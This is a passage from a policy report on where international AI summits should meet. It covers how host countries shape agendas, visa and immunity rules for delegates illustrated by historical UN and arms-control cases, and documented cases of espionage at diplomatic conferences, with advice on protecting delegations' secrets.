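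The change of president explains the American refusal in Paris more easily than the choice of host does. Biden's administration supported the texts at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, and Trump's opposed international regulation in Paris and again in Shenzhen, so each administration kept its position under two different hosts. The British refusal is harder to attribute, because Britain objected to a text that France had drafted, and another host might have written more about national security.

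The evidence is strongest that hosts shape the topics and the guest list. They probably also have some influence on the wording, at least when no major guest objects. There is little evidence that a host can get a leading AI power to sign something it opposes. The choice of host therefore matters more for countries that want a subject on the agenda than for those that want the United States or China to accept a limit.

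### The records that would settle it

The most useful record would be the successive drafts of each declaration, with notes showing which government asked for each change. Researchers could then compare the host's first draft with the signed text and count how many of the host's priorities survived. They would also need each host's original agenda and full list of invitations, including those that governments declined. If they also knew what each government wanted beforehand, they could adapt Warntjen's method to check whether hosts do better than a model predicts.

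The UN's Global Dialogue moves from Geneva to New York in May 2027 with the same mandate, and neither Switzerland nor the United States provides a co-chair. A change in who attends would therefore be better evidence of the location's effect than anything from the AI summits so far, where the host also runs the meeting.

The other pair is Geneva in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028, where participants are supposed to develop one joint declaration across both summits. If the Emirates' version replaces Swiss priorities with Emirati ones and largely the same governments take part, the change of host will be the most likely reason.

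## Who can enter: visas, accreditation and immunity

A delegate invited to an AI summit still needs border officials to admit them to the country and the meeting's organizer to admit them to the building. The host government usually controls both decisions. For a United Nations meeting in New York, by contrast, the United States controls entry to the country, while the UN decides who can enter the building.

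A state can generally refuse entry to any foreigner without giving a reason, except where it has agreed to limit that power, normally by treaty. The best-known example is the treaty on access to the UN in New York, and the disputes over it show how reliable such agreements are.

### Who can travel to the UN in New York

A headquarters agreement is a treaty between an international organisation and its host state on access, immunities and security. The United Nations and the United States signed theirs in 1947. It forbids American authorities from obstructing five groups of people travelling to or from the UN's headquarters.

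| Whom the United States must let through | Who that could be at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
|---|---|
| Representatives of member states, UN officials, and their families | A minister, or a diplomat from a permanent mission |
| Experts on missions for the UN | A member of the UN's scientific panel on AI |
| Journalists whom the UN has accredited after consulting the United States | A technology reporter |
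| Representatives of non-governmental organisations with consultative status | A digital rights group that has this status |
| Other people whom the UN invites on official business | A company researcher whom the UN asks to speak |

These rights apply regardless of relations between the United States and the visitor's government. If a visitor needs a visa, the United States must issue it free of charge and "as promptly as possible". It may ask for evidence that the visitor belongs to one of the five groups, and it may limit the visa to the headquarters and its surroundings.

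The United States keeps full control over the entry of everyone else. It could turn away a company engineer who signed up for the Dialogue's New York meeting in May 2027 but had no UN invitation. The agreement also sets no deadline for issuing visas, and for a two-day meeting, a visa that arrives a week late has the same effect as a refusal.

### The disputed security exception

The agreement has no clause that lets the United States reject someone in these groups as a security risk. The US government relies instead on the August 1947 resolution approving the agreement. In it, Congress wrote that nothing in the agreement weakened the country's right to safeguard its security and to control the entry of foreigners into any territory other than the headquarters, its surroundings and the route there.

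The United States and the UN disagree about how to read that sentence. The United States holds that the right to safeguard security stands by itself and so also covers people on their way to the UN, while the UN holds that Congress only kept control over the rest of the country. UN lawyers objected to the American reading in papers from about 1953. They were willing to help keep visitors with restricted visas near the headquarters, but argued that accepting a US right to deny access on security grounds would also mean accepting that the United States could revoke any other right in the agreement in the same way.

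If negotiation fails, three arbitrators decide the dispute. The UN Secretary-General and the US Secretary of State each name one, and those two arbitrators choose the third. Either side can also ask the General Assembly to seek an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice.

The UN tried to use this procedure in early 1988, after Congress had ordered the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) office at the UN to close. The court advised that the United States had to accept arbitration. The United States did not appoint an arbitrator, and an American judge ended the dispute in June by ruling that the law did not apply to the office. The procedure took months even though both sides knew the facts, so it is far too slow to help someone who needs a visa next week.

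### Why the General Assembly moved to Geneva in 1988

Later that year, the PLO's chairman, Yasser Arafat, applied for a visa to address the General Assembly. He had spoken there in 1974 with an American visa. This time Secretary of State George Shultz refused, citing the PLO's involvement in terrorism.

The UN's legal counsel, Carl-August Fleischhauer, told a UN committee on 28 November that the refusal violated the headquarters agreement, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Arabs Push for U.N. Move to Geneva* (1988). The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* records his argument that the rules on people whom the UN invites covered Arafat because he was coming to take part in the Assembly's work.

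Two days later, the UN General Assembly voted 151 to 2, with one abstention, for a resolution titled *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (1988). The resolution declared the refusal a breach of international law and urged the United States to reverse it. The United States replied on 1 December that its reasons were "fully consistent with the Headquarters Agreement" and that it saw no basis for changing its decision.

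The Assembly then moved its debate on Palestine to the UN's office in Geneva, where Arafat spoke on 13 December. The debate had been due to start in New York on 1 December, so the refusal delayed it by less than two weeks. The United States had said it would not block a move. On 14 December, after Arafat renounced terrorism at a press conference in Geneva, the United States agreed to open talks with the PLO.

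The Assembly could do this because it decides where it meets and had a second seat with a large enough hall. An AI summit has neither advantage. The host has rented the building, hired the staff and sent the invitations. If it refuses a minister a visa, the other governments can only complain, stay away or meet on their own later.

### The refusal that changed nothing

In September 2013 the United States refused a visa to Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, who wanted to attend the UN General Assembly's annual meeting of leaders, according to Global Issues' *The Day the UN General Assembly Abandoned its New York City Home* (2022). The International Criminal Court wanted him for war crimes and genocide. Hassan Ali, a Sudanese diplomat, complained to the Assembly's legal committee that the refusal was a "great and deliberate violation" of the headquarters agreement.

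The Assembly stayed in New York and Bashir did not speak. Sudan relied on the same treaty as the PLO, but few governments wanted to move a meeting for a man facing those charges. The treaty therefore protects visitors best when many other governments are willing to act on it.

The number of visa refusals also understates how many people a host keeps away. Global Issues mentions Kim Il Sung of North Korea, Saddam Hussein of Iraq and Hafez al-Assad of Syria, who never addressed the UN and perhaps never applied for a visa. Researchers who expect a refusal or a long interview about their work may decline an invitation to an AI meeting without applying.

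### South Africa and the Miami G20

The G20 has no treaty on access. South Africa has been a member since 1999, but the United States did not invite it to the December 2026 summit in Miami. *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that the official participant list leaves out South Africa and adds Poland, a non-member.

Trump announced the exclusion in November 2025, after boycotting South Africa's G20 summit. He repeated claims, which South Africa rejects, about the treatment of white Afrikaners, and accused the country of failing to hand over the presidency properly. Secretary of State Marco Rubio then wrote that Washington would not invite the South African government to take part "during our presidency", according to Modern Ghana's *South Africa prepared to 'take a break' from G20 after US ban* (2025).

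The exclusion affects who can discuss AI. "Super intelligence" is one of the American presidency's three themes, alongside deregulation and energy supply, according to Mereja's *AU G20 seat* (2026). The United States invited 13 guest countries, none of them African, so the African Union will be the only African participant in Miami.

Other members objected to South Africa's exclusion but did not stop it. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz called for the country's inclusion, and the chairperson of the African Union Commission condemned the decision. South Africa's envoy in New Delhi, Anil Sooklal, argued that no single country could change the G20's membership, according to ANI's *South Africa Envoy Criticizes US Over G20 Exclusion* (2026). But South Africa did not ask anyone to boycott the summit. A presidential spokesman said it would be "unhelpful" if the G20 collapsed, according to Vanguard's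 *South Africa will 'take a break' from G20 after US ban* (2025), and South Africa planned to return when Britain took over the presidency.

By October 2026, South Africa's ambassador in Washington, Roelf Meyer, was saying that his country had moved on and was already talking to Britain, according to Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026). He added that South Africa would attend the B20, the G20's business forum, in Washington in November. The United States had therefore excluded South Africa's government from the summit without closing the border to South Africans. A promise of visas would not have helped South Africa, which needed a rule that every member gets an invitation.

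The AI summits would need such a rule even more, because they have no fixed membership, so a government that a host leaves out cannot argue that it is entitled to attend as a member. Rotating the host reduces the problem, as it does for South Africa, because the next host can invite the government again. But the government would still miss a year, and would have no say at the summit if the others agreed on something in that time.

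### Protection after arrival

Delegates admitted to the host country may still need protection from its police and courts. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers have it automatically under customary international law. The International Court of Justice held in 2002 that this law protects a serving foreign minister from arrest abroad. Whether a minister for digital affairs has the same protection is much less clear. This matters for the Swiss summit because Switzerland wants ministers responsible for AI to attend.

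These ministers can rely on the rules for special missions. A special mission is a temporary delegation that one state sends to another, with the other's consent, to deal with a specific matter. Under the UN's 1969 Convention on Special Missions, the host may not arrest the delegates, enter their offices without consent or seize their documents, and must let them communicate freely with their government. Switzerland has joined the convention, but the United States, China and Russia have not. Customary law gives some of the same protections. In 2018, for example, the English Court of Appeal held that it protects members of special missions from arrest and criminal prosecution while they are in the country.

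The convention also lets delegations from two states meet in a third, but only with that state's express consent. This provision suits American and Chinese officials meeting in Geneva. A summit of a hundred governments fits the definition less well, because its delegates come mainly to deal with one another. Many also come from countries that have not joined the convention. A written agreement with the host would remove doubt about the delegates' legal status.

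Under the Swiss Confederation's *Host State Ordinance* (2007), the staff of embassies and of permanent missions in Geneva have immunity as soon as the foreign ministry authorises them to take up their posts. Other bodies need an agreement with the Federal Council. A small government can therefore send a delegate with immunity by choosing a diplomat who already works at its mission in Geneva, since a specialist who flies in from the capital does not have this status.

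### How the Swiss protected arms control delegations

Switzerland settled the matter for American arms control negotiators with an exchange of letters. The oldest agreement dates from 21 and 22 November 1972, as the SALT II talks opened in Geneva.

On 17 October 1980, the United States and the Soviet Union began preliminary talks in Geneva on theatre nuclear forces, the nuclear weapons meant for use within a region such as Europe. The United Nations' *Échange de lettres constituant un accord* (1982) contains a letter that the Swiss foreign minister, Pierre Aubert, wrote to the American ambassador, Richard Vine, that day. Aubert offered the American delegation and its members the status, privileges and immunities that the Swiss had given the two SALT delegations in 1972. Vine accepted by return letter, and the agreement took effect immediately.

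The letters took up about a page because they referred to the 1972 agreement instead of repeating its terms. Aubert also noted that the federal government was acting with the canton of Geneva. Cantonal police patrol the city, so their cooperation matters more to delegates out in Geneva than a federal promise does.

Both governments used the method again for the talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1981 and for the START talks in June 1982, according to the notes in *U.S.-USSR Nuclear Arms Negotiations* (1985). They used it again in March 1985 for the talks on nuclear and space weapons.

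The 1980 letters do not list the privileges, but Switzerland's 1946 agreement with the UN, which UN Geneva publishes, contains a similar set for government representatives. Together with the Convention on Special Missions, it gives a good idea of what an agreement for an AI delegation would cover:

- **Persons.** The host may not arrest delegates or take them to court over what they say and do in their official role. Immigration restrictions do not apply to them or their spouses.
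- **Premises.** Police and other officials need the delegation's consent to enter its offices.
- **Papers.** The host may not search, copy or seize the delegation's documents.
- **Communications.** Delegates may use codes, and may send and receive papers by courier or in sealed bags.

The phrase "all papers and documents" in the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations was written with paper in mind. It probably also covers files on a laptop or phone, but an agreement for an AI summit should say so, because customs officers in many countries claim the power to search electronic devices at the border.

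### Company staff and independent scientists

Company staff get no immunity simply by attending an AI summit. Under the ordinance, the Swiss Confederation grants individuals immunity in the interest of the institution they serve, not for their own benefit. Delegates have immunity because a state sent them, but companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek are not among the institutions whose staff are eligible for immunity under Swiss law.

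Attendees face a small risk of arrest. In May 2015 Swiss police arrested seven football officials at a Zurich hotel, days before a congress of FIFA, football's world governing body, at the request of the United States, which wanted to prosecute them for corruption. FIFA is a private association, so its officials had no immunity. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, while she was changing planes in Vancouver, again at American request. Neither case involved an AI meeting, but both arrests happened in third countries, so meeting in a third country does not by itself protect a company executive from a rival power's prosecutors.

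A government can solve this by making the engineer part of its own delegation. The engineer then shares the delegation's immunity if the host accepts the list of names. This works best for companies that trust their government, and the engineer may have to follow the government's instructions during the talks. Independent scientists have more reason to refuse, since they would no longer look independent.

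Experts on missions for the UN have immunity for what they say and do in that work, and members of its scientific panel on AI would probably qualify. This immunity does not necessarily protect them at a summit that the UN does not organise.

Switzerland can also choose to protect private bodies. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (2022), a private organisation in Geneva that mediates in armed conflicts, has an agreement with the Federal Council that guarantees its freedom to meet, discuss, decide and publish on Swiss territory. The agreement also makes its archives and documents inviolable. A research institute that brought American and Chinese scientists together could ask for similar protection. A commercial AI company would have a weaker case, because Switzerland would be protecting its business secrets as well as its diplomacy.

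### Sanctions, export controls and travel advice

Travel bans are the clearest obstacle for a host that wants to admit everyone. Switzerland, for example, applies the European Union's sanctions on Russia. EU travel bans normally make an exception for conferences that the UN convenes, but the UN is not convening the Geneva summit, so a Russian official on the sanctions list would probably need special permission from the Swiss authorities. For the Global Dialogue, the host's duty to the UN would take precedence over the ban.

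Sanctions on companies have less effect on travel. In 2019, for example, the US Commerce Department put the Chinese AI company SenseTime on its Entity List, which restricts the US technology the company can buy but does not prevent its researchers from attending a meeting in Geneva.

Export controls restrict what people say more than where they go. Under American rules, telling a foreign citizen about controlled technology can count as an export, even in casual conversation. Published research is exempt. A cautious company may therefore send a policy officer instead of an engineer, or tell the engineer to discuss only published work. Swiss immunity would not protect an American engineer from these rules, because the United States would enforce them at home.

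A government can also advise its own researchers not to travel, and the host can do nothing about that. The advice may not be public, so when a researcher politely declines an invitation, the organiser can't tell whether they were busy, feared questioning at the border or had been told to stay at home. Attendance lists alone are therefore poor evidence of how much travel advice affects a meeting.

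### What a host agreement for an AI summit would need

The UN also makes agreements with host countries for individual conferences. According to a UN collection of legal texts, it signed one with Austria on 3 February 1983 for a conference that opened in Vienna on 1 March. The AI summit series has no organisation that could sign for the guests, but Switzerland could offer every participating government the same letter and let each accept it, as Vine did in 1980.

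The letter would first have to guarantee entry. Switzerland would promise visas by a fixed date to everyone on a government's list, whatever its relations with that government. Swiss visas normally allow travel throughout the Schengen area, Europe's zone without internal border checks. Another member's objection can block such a visa, so Switzerland would also have to agree to issue visas valid only in Switzerland when necessary.

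The letter would then have to specify whom it protects, for what dates, and whether it covers company staff and scientists on a government's list. Its protection for documents should explicitly cover laptops, phones and encrypted messages. If Switzerland wants to keep the right to refuse someone as a security risk, the letter should state that right and who decides, because the United States and the UN have argued about an unclear exception since the 1950s. Arbitration would be too slow, so a named official should have to answer complaints within a day or two. A delegate who still cannot enter should be able to take part by video.

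The host may reasonably object that immunity also protects spies. Giving it to everyone at the Geneva summit would be reckless, since most participants will attend public sessions and don't need it. The letter could cover only government delegations and the experts they bring to the closed talks. Like any host, Switzerland would keep the right to expel a delegate who abused the privilege.

Delegations should ask for the text well before June 2027. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Regime of privileges and immunities* explains that Switzerland publishes its headquarters agreements in its official collection of federal law, so delegations could also look there for an agreement on the summit. International publication can take much longer. The START letters of June 1982 appear in a volume of the UN's treaty series dated December 1999.

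## Whether delegations can keep secrets at a host's venue

Immunity bars the host's police from searching a delegation's offices or seizing its papers. It protects much less against eavesdropping, because a delegation cannot complain about surveillance it doesn't notice.

Hosts promise security without distinguishing physical protection from confidentiality. Delegations have to rely on the host to protect their people from attack in a foreign city, but the host may also be listening to their talks.

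### Soldiers, police and closed airspace

The Geneva cantonal police led the security operation for the one-day meeting between Biden and Putin in Geneva in June 2021. They worked with the federal police, forces from other cantons and the two presidents' own security teams, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Bilateral meetings with the USA and Russia*. AP's *Swiss detail extra security measures for Biden-Putin summit* put the planned deployment at up to 3,000 police and soldiers, including up to 1,000 soldiers. Soldiers guarded foreign diplomatic buildings, the government restricted the airspace for three days, and the public could not use the lake or the lakeside streets in the city centre, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland beefs up security for Biden-Putin summit*.

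Larger meetings need more security. The Swiss government approved up to 4,000 military personnel for the 2024 conference on peace in Ukraine, held at the Bürgenstock resort above Lake Lucerne (Swiss Federal Council, *High-level conference on peace in Ukraine*). Switzerland also had security costs when France hosted the G7 in June 2026 in Évian, on the French shore of Lake Geneva. The cantons of Geneva, Vaud and Valais asked the federal government to help with their costs, and it agreed to contribute (Swiss Federal Council, *G7 summit in Évian*, 2026). According to the Swiss Federal Council, parliament must approve any deployment of more than 2,000 soldiers or lasting more than three weeks, so planning for a big leaders' summit in Switzerland has to start months ahead.

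Comparable figures for AI summits are scarce. An operation on the scale of 2021 would cost far more than the CHF 600,000 set aside for security in the Swiss draft budget for 2027. The cantons and the federal government would probably pay for it from their own budgets, as they did for the G7, so a summit's published budget can greatly understate the cost of security.

Police guarding a minister at a summit need floor plans, room bookings, arrival times, camera feeds and keys. An intelligence service could use the same information to work out which room to listen to and when. At COP27, the 2022 UN climate conference in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, Egyptian police worked even in the part of the venue designated as United Nations territory. The UN climate office said this was necessary for an event of that size and that the officers worked under the direction of the UN's security department, according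 to The Independent's *UN probes Egypt police misconduct claims at climate talks*. The UN does not run the AI summits, so police there would normally answer only to the host.

### Who has listened at international meetings

Governments rarely admit to spying on a conference, so the known cases are those that someone leaked or discovered. These cases involve hosts, guests and governments that were not taking part.

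| Meeting | Known or suspected listener | Its role | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20, London, 2009 | British intelligence; US intelligence | Host; guest | Leaked documents |
| Climate conference, Copenhagen, 2009 | US intelligence and partner services | Guest | Leaked document |
| Iran nuclear talks, 2014–15 | Unknown; many experts suspect Israel, which denies it | Outsider | A security company and Swiss prosecutors |
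| Climate conference, Sharm el-Sheikh, 2022 | Egypt, which denies it | Host | Technical analysis of an app; delegates' complaints |
| Climate conference, Dubai, 2023 | Adnoc, the Emirati state oil company | Owned by the host state | A label on an email |

**London.** Britain is the best-supported case of a host spying on its guests. In June 2013 The Guardian reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. According to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, the newspaper alleged that GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, had monitored communications at two G20 meetings in London in April and September 2009. GCHQ allegedly tricked delegates into using internet cafes it had prepared for this monitoring. The documents also indicated that US intelligence had intercepted Russian President Dmitry Medvedev's communications during his visit.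 The Christian Science Monitor's *Will new British surveillance revelations fuel another hacking backlash?* reports that Britain also hacked the communications of South Africa's foreign ministry.

One of the leaked documents, the British tasking note *Turkey at the G20 pre-meeting in London September 2-5 2009* (Der Spiegel, 2014), names the Turkish finance minister, Mehmet Şimşek, as a target and lists officials from the treasury, the central bank and the Turkish embassy as "possibles". GCHQ wanted to know what Turkey thought of the aims that leaders had agreed in April, whether it supported tighter financial regulation and how willing it was to cooperate with the rest of the G20. A negotiator would ask the same questions. Turkey was Britain's NATO ally, so an alliance with the host does not guarantee that a delegation's secrets are safe.

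The documents came from inside the agencies, so there is little doubt about who was responsible. But a tasking note only shows what an agency wanted to find out, not what GCHQ heard about Turkey's position or whether British ministers gained anything from it.

**Copenhagen.** Later in 2009, the United States spied on a climate conference it was attending as a guest. The evidence is the NSA's *UN Climate Change Conference in Copenhagen* (2009), a top-secret briefing from the agency's internal website, also leaked by Snowden. The World (2014) describes it as barely more than a page long and mostly ordinary background. But one of the last two paragraphs refers to China's efforts to coordinate its position with India and to a secret Danish plan to rescue the talks if they began to fail. In the other, the NSA promises American negotiators more intercepted information during the conference.

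Denmark controlled the building as host, but this did not keep its own plan secret. The attribution is again strong because of the document's source. It is much less clear how much the spying helped. An unnamed Danish official told the newspaper Information that it may have given the Americans a "huge advantage". The World also raised the possibility that the NSA told President Obama about a private meeting between China and several other countries. He joined the meeting uninvited, and the modest final deal resulted. The NSA's role here is speculation, since the briefing dates from the conference's opening day and cannot show how he found out. Fox News' *NSA reportedly spied during 2009 UN climate conference in Copenhagen* also notes that the document does not explain how the agency planned to keep collecting information during the talks.

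The third kind of listener is not a party to the talks. In 2014 and 2015, Iran negotiated limits on its nuclear programme with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany, mostly in hotels in Switzerland and Austria. In early 2015, the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered spyware on its own systems and named it Duqu 2.0 because it resembled an older program, Duqu. Kaspersky's *The Mystery of Duqu 2.0* linked some of the spyware's infections to venues for the Iran talks.

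The pattern of infections strongly suggests that the attackers chose hotels because of the Iran nuclear talks. When Kaspersky looked for other victims, it found the spyware at three luxury hotels and at none of the thousands of other hotels it tested. All three infected hotels had hosted the talks (Entous and Yadron, *Spy Virus Linked to Israel Targeted Hotels Used for Iran Nuclear Talks*, 2015). Two of them were infected two to three weeks before the negotiators arrived (Nextgov, *Spies Hacked Iran Nuclear Talk Hotels*, 2015). The attackers may have been able to listen to conversations and copy files. However, Kaspersky could not establish whether they had targeted individual participants (Global Voices, *Stuxnet-Like Digital Attack on Iran Nuclear Talks May Have Come from Israel*, 2015).

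Swiss investigators provided separate confirmation. Switzerland's intelligence service suspected a foreign service and alerted prosecutors, who seized computers in Geneva in May 2015, before Kaspersky had commented publicly (Swissinfo's *Authorities investigate cyberattack at nuclear talks*). The attorney general's office later confirmed that a significant number of computers at a Geneva hotel contained espionage malware. A source told Swissinfo that it was the Hotel President Wilson, which had hosted talks on Iran a month before the investigation opened (*Swiss halt inquiry into political espionage case*). The prosecutors never found out who was responsible and closed the case in November 2016 (The Local's *Malware used to spy on Iran talks in Geneva*, 2016).

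The spying is therefore well established, but it is not clear who did it. Suspicion falls on Israel, which strongly opposed the talks, because security experts believe that Israelis developed the original Duqu. Nextgov also reports that American officials already knew Israel had spied on the talks in 2014. Israel called the reports baseless, according to Nebehay's *Swiss and Austrians probe possible cyberattack on Iran nuclear talks*. Similar code is suggestive, but programmers can copy code or plant misleading clues. Kaspersky, which Nextgov describes as having ties to the Russian government, did not accuse any state. The American company Symantec also found code in common with Duqu, so the technical link does not rest only on a Russian firm's findings. *Duqu 2.0*, an entry in the Council on Foreign Relations' database of cyber operations, lists Israel only as the suspected sponsor.

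This case is mixed evidence for choosing a neutral host. Swiss neutrality did not keep a foreign intelligence service out of the hotel's computers. But Swiss intelligence raised the alarm and Swiss prosecutors publicly confirmed the malware, which they probably would not have done if Switzerland had installed it.

**Sharm el-Sheikh.** The complaints about Egypt in 2022 were louder than those about Britain, but the evidence was weaker. Egypt's communications ministry made an official app for COP27 with schedules, speaker profiles and bus routes. Users had to enter their passport number and turn on location tracking, according to Context's *I Spy?* (2022), and the app could access their camera, microphone and contacts. Frans Imbert-Vier, whose Swiss security company analysed the app, called it "a spying tool". It was downloaded more than 10,000 times, roughly once for every four registered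 participants.

An app's ability to read a phone's contents does not prove that it has done so. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, found the app "highly intrusive" but said outsiders could not tell whether the government was collecting data through it (Zemelyte, 2022, *‘Weaponised app’*). Egypt's envoy, Wael Aboulmagd, said that a cybersecurity assessment had refuted the accusation, and that Google and Apple would never have allowed such an app in their stores. The argument about the stores is weak, since people grant most of these permissions themselves when they install an app.

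There were also complaints about filming. Germany protested to Egypt about the monitoring of its pavilion, and the UN opened an inquiry into the conduct of the Egyptian police. DW's *UN investigates allegations of Egypt surveillance at COP27* (2022) reports that Aboulmagd called the accusation "ludicrous" because the panel in question was open to the public. That is a fair answer about the panel, but it does not address the account of Liane Schalatek of the Heinrich Böll Foundation, who had attended these conferences since 2008 and described cameras pointing at speakers' faces in internal coordination meetings. Her account is good evidence that filming took place, though it does not establish who wanted the pictures or why.

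In 2023, The Guardian asked the organisers of COP28, the upcoming climate conference in Dubai, about criticism of its president, Sultan al-Jaber, who also ran the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company (Adnoc). Their reply was labelled "Adnoc classification: internal". The organisers had claimed to use separate servers, but technical analysis showed that they shared email servers with Adnoc, which could read their messages, according to VOA's *Emirate Oil Firm Reading COP28 E-mails* (2023). The organisers then acknowledged that they had consulted Adnoc about the newspaper's questions.

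The sharing of servers is well documented, but Adnoc's access may have resulted from careless organisation rather than an intelligence operation. It is not known whether Adnoc staff read other governments' messages, though they would have had a motive because the conference was discussing the future of oil. The Centre for Climate Reporting, a group of investigative journalists, found that Adnoc employees had important roles at the summit, including as climate negotiators.

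The Emirates also have large AI companies with close ties to the government. Delegations to the 2028 AI summit there should ask who runs the organisers' email and which companies' staff can read it before they send comments on a draft declaration. They should ask every other host the same questions, since a summit office short of money may accept a technology company's offer of free IT.

### Secure rooms, tents and embassies

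Delegations usually hold confidential conversations in a secure room that they build and control themselves, so that outsiders cannot listen in or record. At the 1986 Reykjavik summit, Reagan and his advisers used a small one at the American embassy. It had about eight seats, too few for all the advisers there when Reagan arrived.

A delegation without a suitable embassy can bring its own shelter. When Barack Obama travelled, his aides put up a tent near his hotel suite, with opaque sides and noise-making devices inside. He used it to read classified papers and hold sensitive conversations, even in allied countries, according to a press report quoted by the security expert Schneier (2013) in *Security Tents*. The same report describes soundproofed, foil-lined rooms, preferably without windows. A White House photograph in South China Morning Post's *President Obama uses security tent wherever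 he travels to ensure secrecy* shows Obama discussing the air war in Libya from his tent during a trip to Brazil in 2011.

A secure room protects secrets only if officials use it, and using it is inconvenient. They have to leave their phones outside, wait for a free slot and bring everyone who needs to hear the discussion. At a two-day summit, tired officials will be tempted to agree on the wording of a sentence in the corridor instead.

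A room that a delegation controls protects only its internal discussions. When two delegations talk to each other, at least one of them has to enter a room it does not control. The SALT delegations alternated between their embassies. Two delegations at an AI summit could do the same for their most sensitive conversations and use the host's rooms for material they can accept others overhearing.

Even a superpower can struggle to find good premises. When the United States and the Soviet Union opened new arms talks in Geneva in March 1985, the Americans had to fit 90 people into offices built for half that many. *At Arms Talks* (Keller, 1985) describes five rented floors above a lamp shop and the mission of San Marino. A Marine stood guard, and a sign explained how to handle bags of documents to be burned. But anyone could get close through an underground garage and a cramped lift, which worried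 senior officials. The Soviets worked behind the tall iron fence of their UN mission. On Thursdays, the two sides held their formal session in the Americans' eighth-floor conference room.

American arms negotiators had been working in Geneva for more than a decade by then, and they still did not have enough secure space. Few small countries have a room at their Geneva mission that would stop a capable eavesdropper. A government that wants protected rooms for its AI delegation in June 2027 needs to start looking well in advance.

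Host governments could help by reserving rooms at the venue that delegations can inspect and fit with their own equipment. A cautious government would still not discuss its most sensitive secrets there, but such a room would be safer than a hotel lobby. Small delegations could also use one instead of borrowing a secure room from a larger delegation, which might eavesdrop on them.

### Phones and laptops

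An infected phone can let a listener hear conversations in a secure room and read years of old messages. Delegates can therefore travel with phones and laptops that hold no old files, and wipe or discard them afterwards. Companies and governments often take this precaution for trips to China. Zemelyte reports that security experts gave COP27 delegates similar advice, but warned that a second phone would not stop anyone from monitoring what they said on it during the conference.

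Refusing to install the host's software is even simpler. Some Western governments reportedly told their officials not to download the Egyptian app. Context reports that Oluwatosin Ogunsola, a Nigerian entrepreneur, used a different transport app, and that an African activist installed the official one for the timetable and then deleted it. A host that wants to avoid such suspicion can put the programme and bus times on an ordinary website that does not ask for a passport number.

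By 2026, AI models could do some of the hacking that used to take a team of specialists. Far more governments and criminal groups may therefore soon be able to carry out an operation like the one against the hotels in 2015.

### Does spying ruin negotiations?

Governments often act as if exposed spying has destroyed their trust. In 2013, Turkey summoned a British diplomat over the surveillance of its finance minister and demanded an "official and satisfying explanation" (Dünya, *Turkey concerned over report that UK spied on Turkish Finance Minister*). After a leak revealed that the United States had spied during the 2009 Copenhagen climate talks, Martin Khor, who had advised developing countries there, asked, "Would you play poker with someone who can see your cards", according to Blue and Green Tomorrow's *Edward Snowden leak reveals US spied during 2009 climate change talks*. The World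 predicted that the disclosure would make it harder for the United States to win trust in later climate talks.

The Iran negotiations are the best-known evidence against this view. Kaspersky published its findings on 10 June 2015, and the parties concluded their agreement less than five weeks later, on 14 July. Iran's ambassador to the UN nuclear agency, Reza Najafi, told reporters that the talks had enemies who would do whatever they could, "so it's not a surprise to us". Another member of the Iranian team said the negotiators had always considered the possibility of eavesdropping, according to Tasnim's *Iranian Team Wary of Eavesdropping on Nuclear Talks*. The other side expected it too. In Geneva in 2013, Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov pointed at a television microphone and joked that its operator was eavesdropping. US Secretary of State John Kerry replied that it "must belong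 to you, not us", according to KSL's *Security, humor mark Iranian nuclear talks*.

Professionals seem to expect spying at diplomatic talks. Before later American-Iranian talks in Oman, a former senior US official told SpyTalk, a newsletter on intelligence, that espionage around such meetings was "standard operating procedure". Negotiators who already assume they are being spied on have little trust to lose when they discover it.

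But the Iran agreement is a weak test of the claim. The suspected spy was not a party to the talks, so the exposure gave Iran and the United States a common complaint and no new reason to distrust each other. If the Iranians had discovered American software on the hotel's computers a month before the deadline, they might have walked out, or they might have stayed because they badly wanted relief from sanctions. The London and Copenhagen cases involved parties to the talks, but the public learned of them only years after the meetings ended.

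Diplomacy can survive the discovery that one party spied on the others, at least when the parties have strong reasons to keep talking. Turkey kept attending the G20, and nearly 200 countries adopted the Paris climate agreement in December 2015, less than two years after the NSA briefing became public.

Spying can also leave one side with a worse agreement without that side knowing it. The classic example is the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, where the main naval powers negotiated limits on their battleships. The American codebreaker Herbert Yardley revealed in *The American Black Chamber* (1931) that his office had read Japan's telegrams. Japan was asking for seven tons of warships for every ten of America's, but its government had cabled the delegation that it could accept six if necessary. The United States, which was hosting the conference, held out for six and got it. Both sides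 signed the resulting treaty, so counting the agreements reached would record the conference as a success and leave out what Japan lost.

### What people leave unsaid

Exposed spying may affect what delegations disclose more than whether they attend. A delegate who expects listeners can still read out a prepared statement, since the other side will hear it anyway, but will be more careful about calling the ministry to ask how far the government would go, or telling allies that a position is negotiable. The chair's job also becomes harder, because a frightened delegation is less likely to confide its limits. At COP27, Schalatek said she was "clearly more uncomfortable than at any other COP before".

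This drawback is hard to observe because delegations don't publish what they decided not to say. Najafi claimed that Iran's precautions had succeeded, but he was talking about keeping the discussions from the public. He did not say whether the precautions had also led Iran to tell the other governments less, or made the agreement narrower than it might have been.

Stolen secrets may do more harm at a meeting about AI than in 2015. A fallback position loses most of its value once the treaty is signed, but a technical weakness in an AI model remains useful to a thief until the company fixes it, and knowledge of how to train a model may stay useful for years. An engineer therefore has a stronger reason than a diplomat to keep quiet in the host's building, even when everyone in the room wants to cooperate.

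The opposite view is that good security habits make the choice of venue much less important. If a delegation uses clean devices, keeps its confidential conversations in its own rooms and assumes that the host can hear everything else, it can work in Beijing, Washington or Geneva. This is plausible for the largest delegations, but small ones would still depend on the host choosing not to spy on them.

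### How to find out

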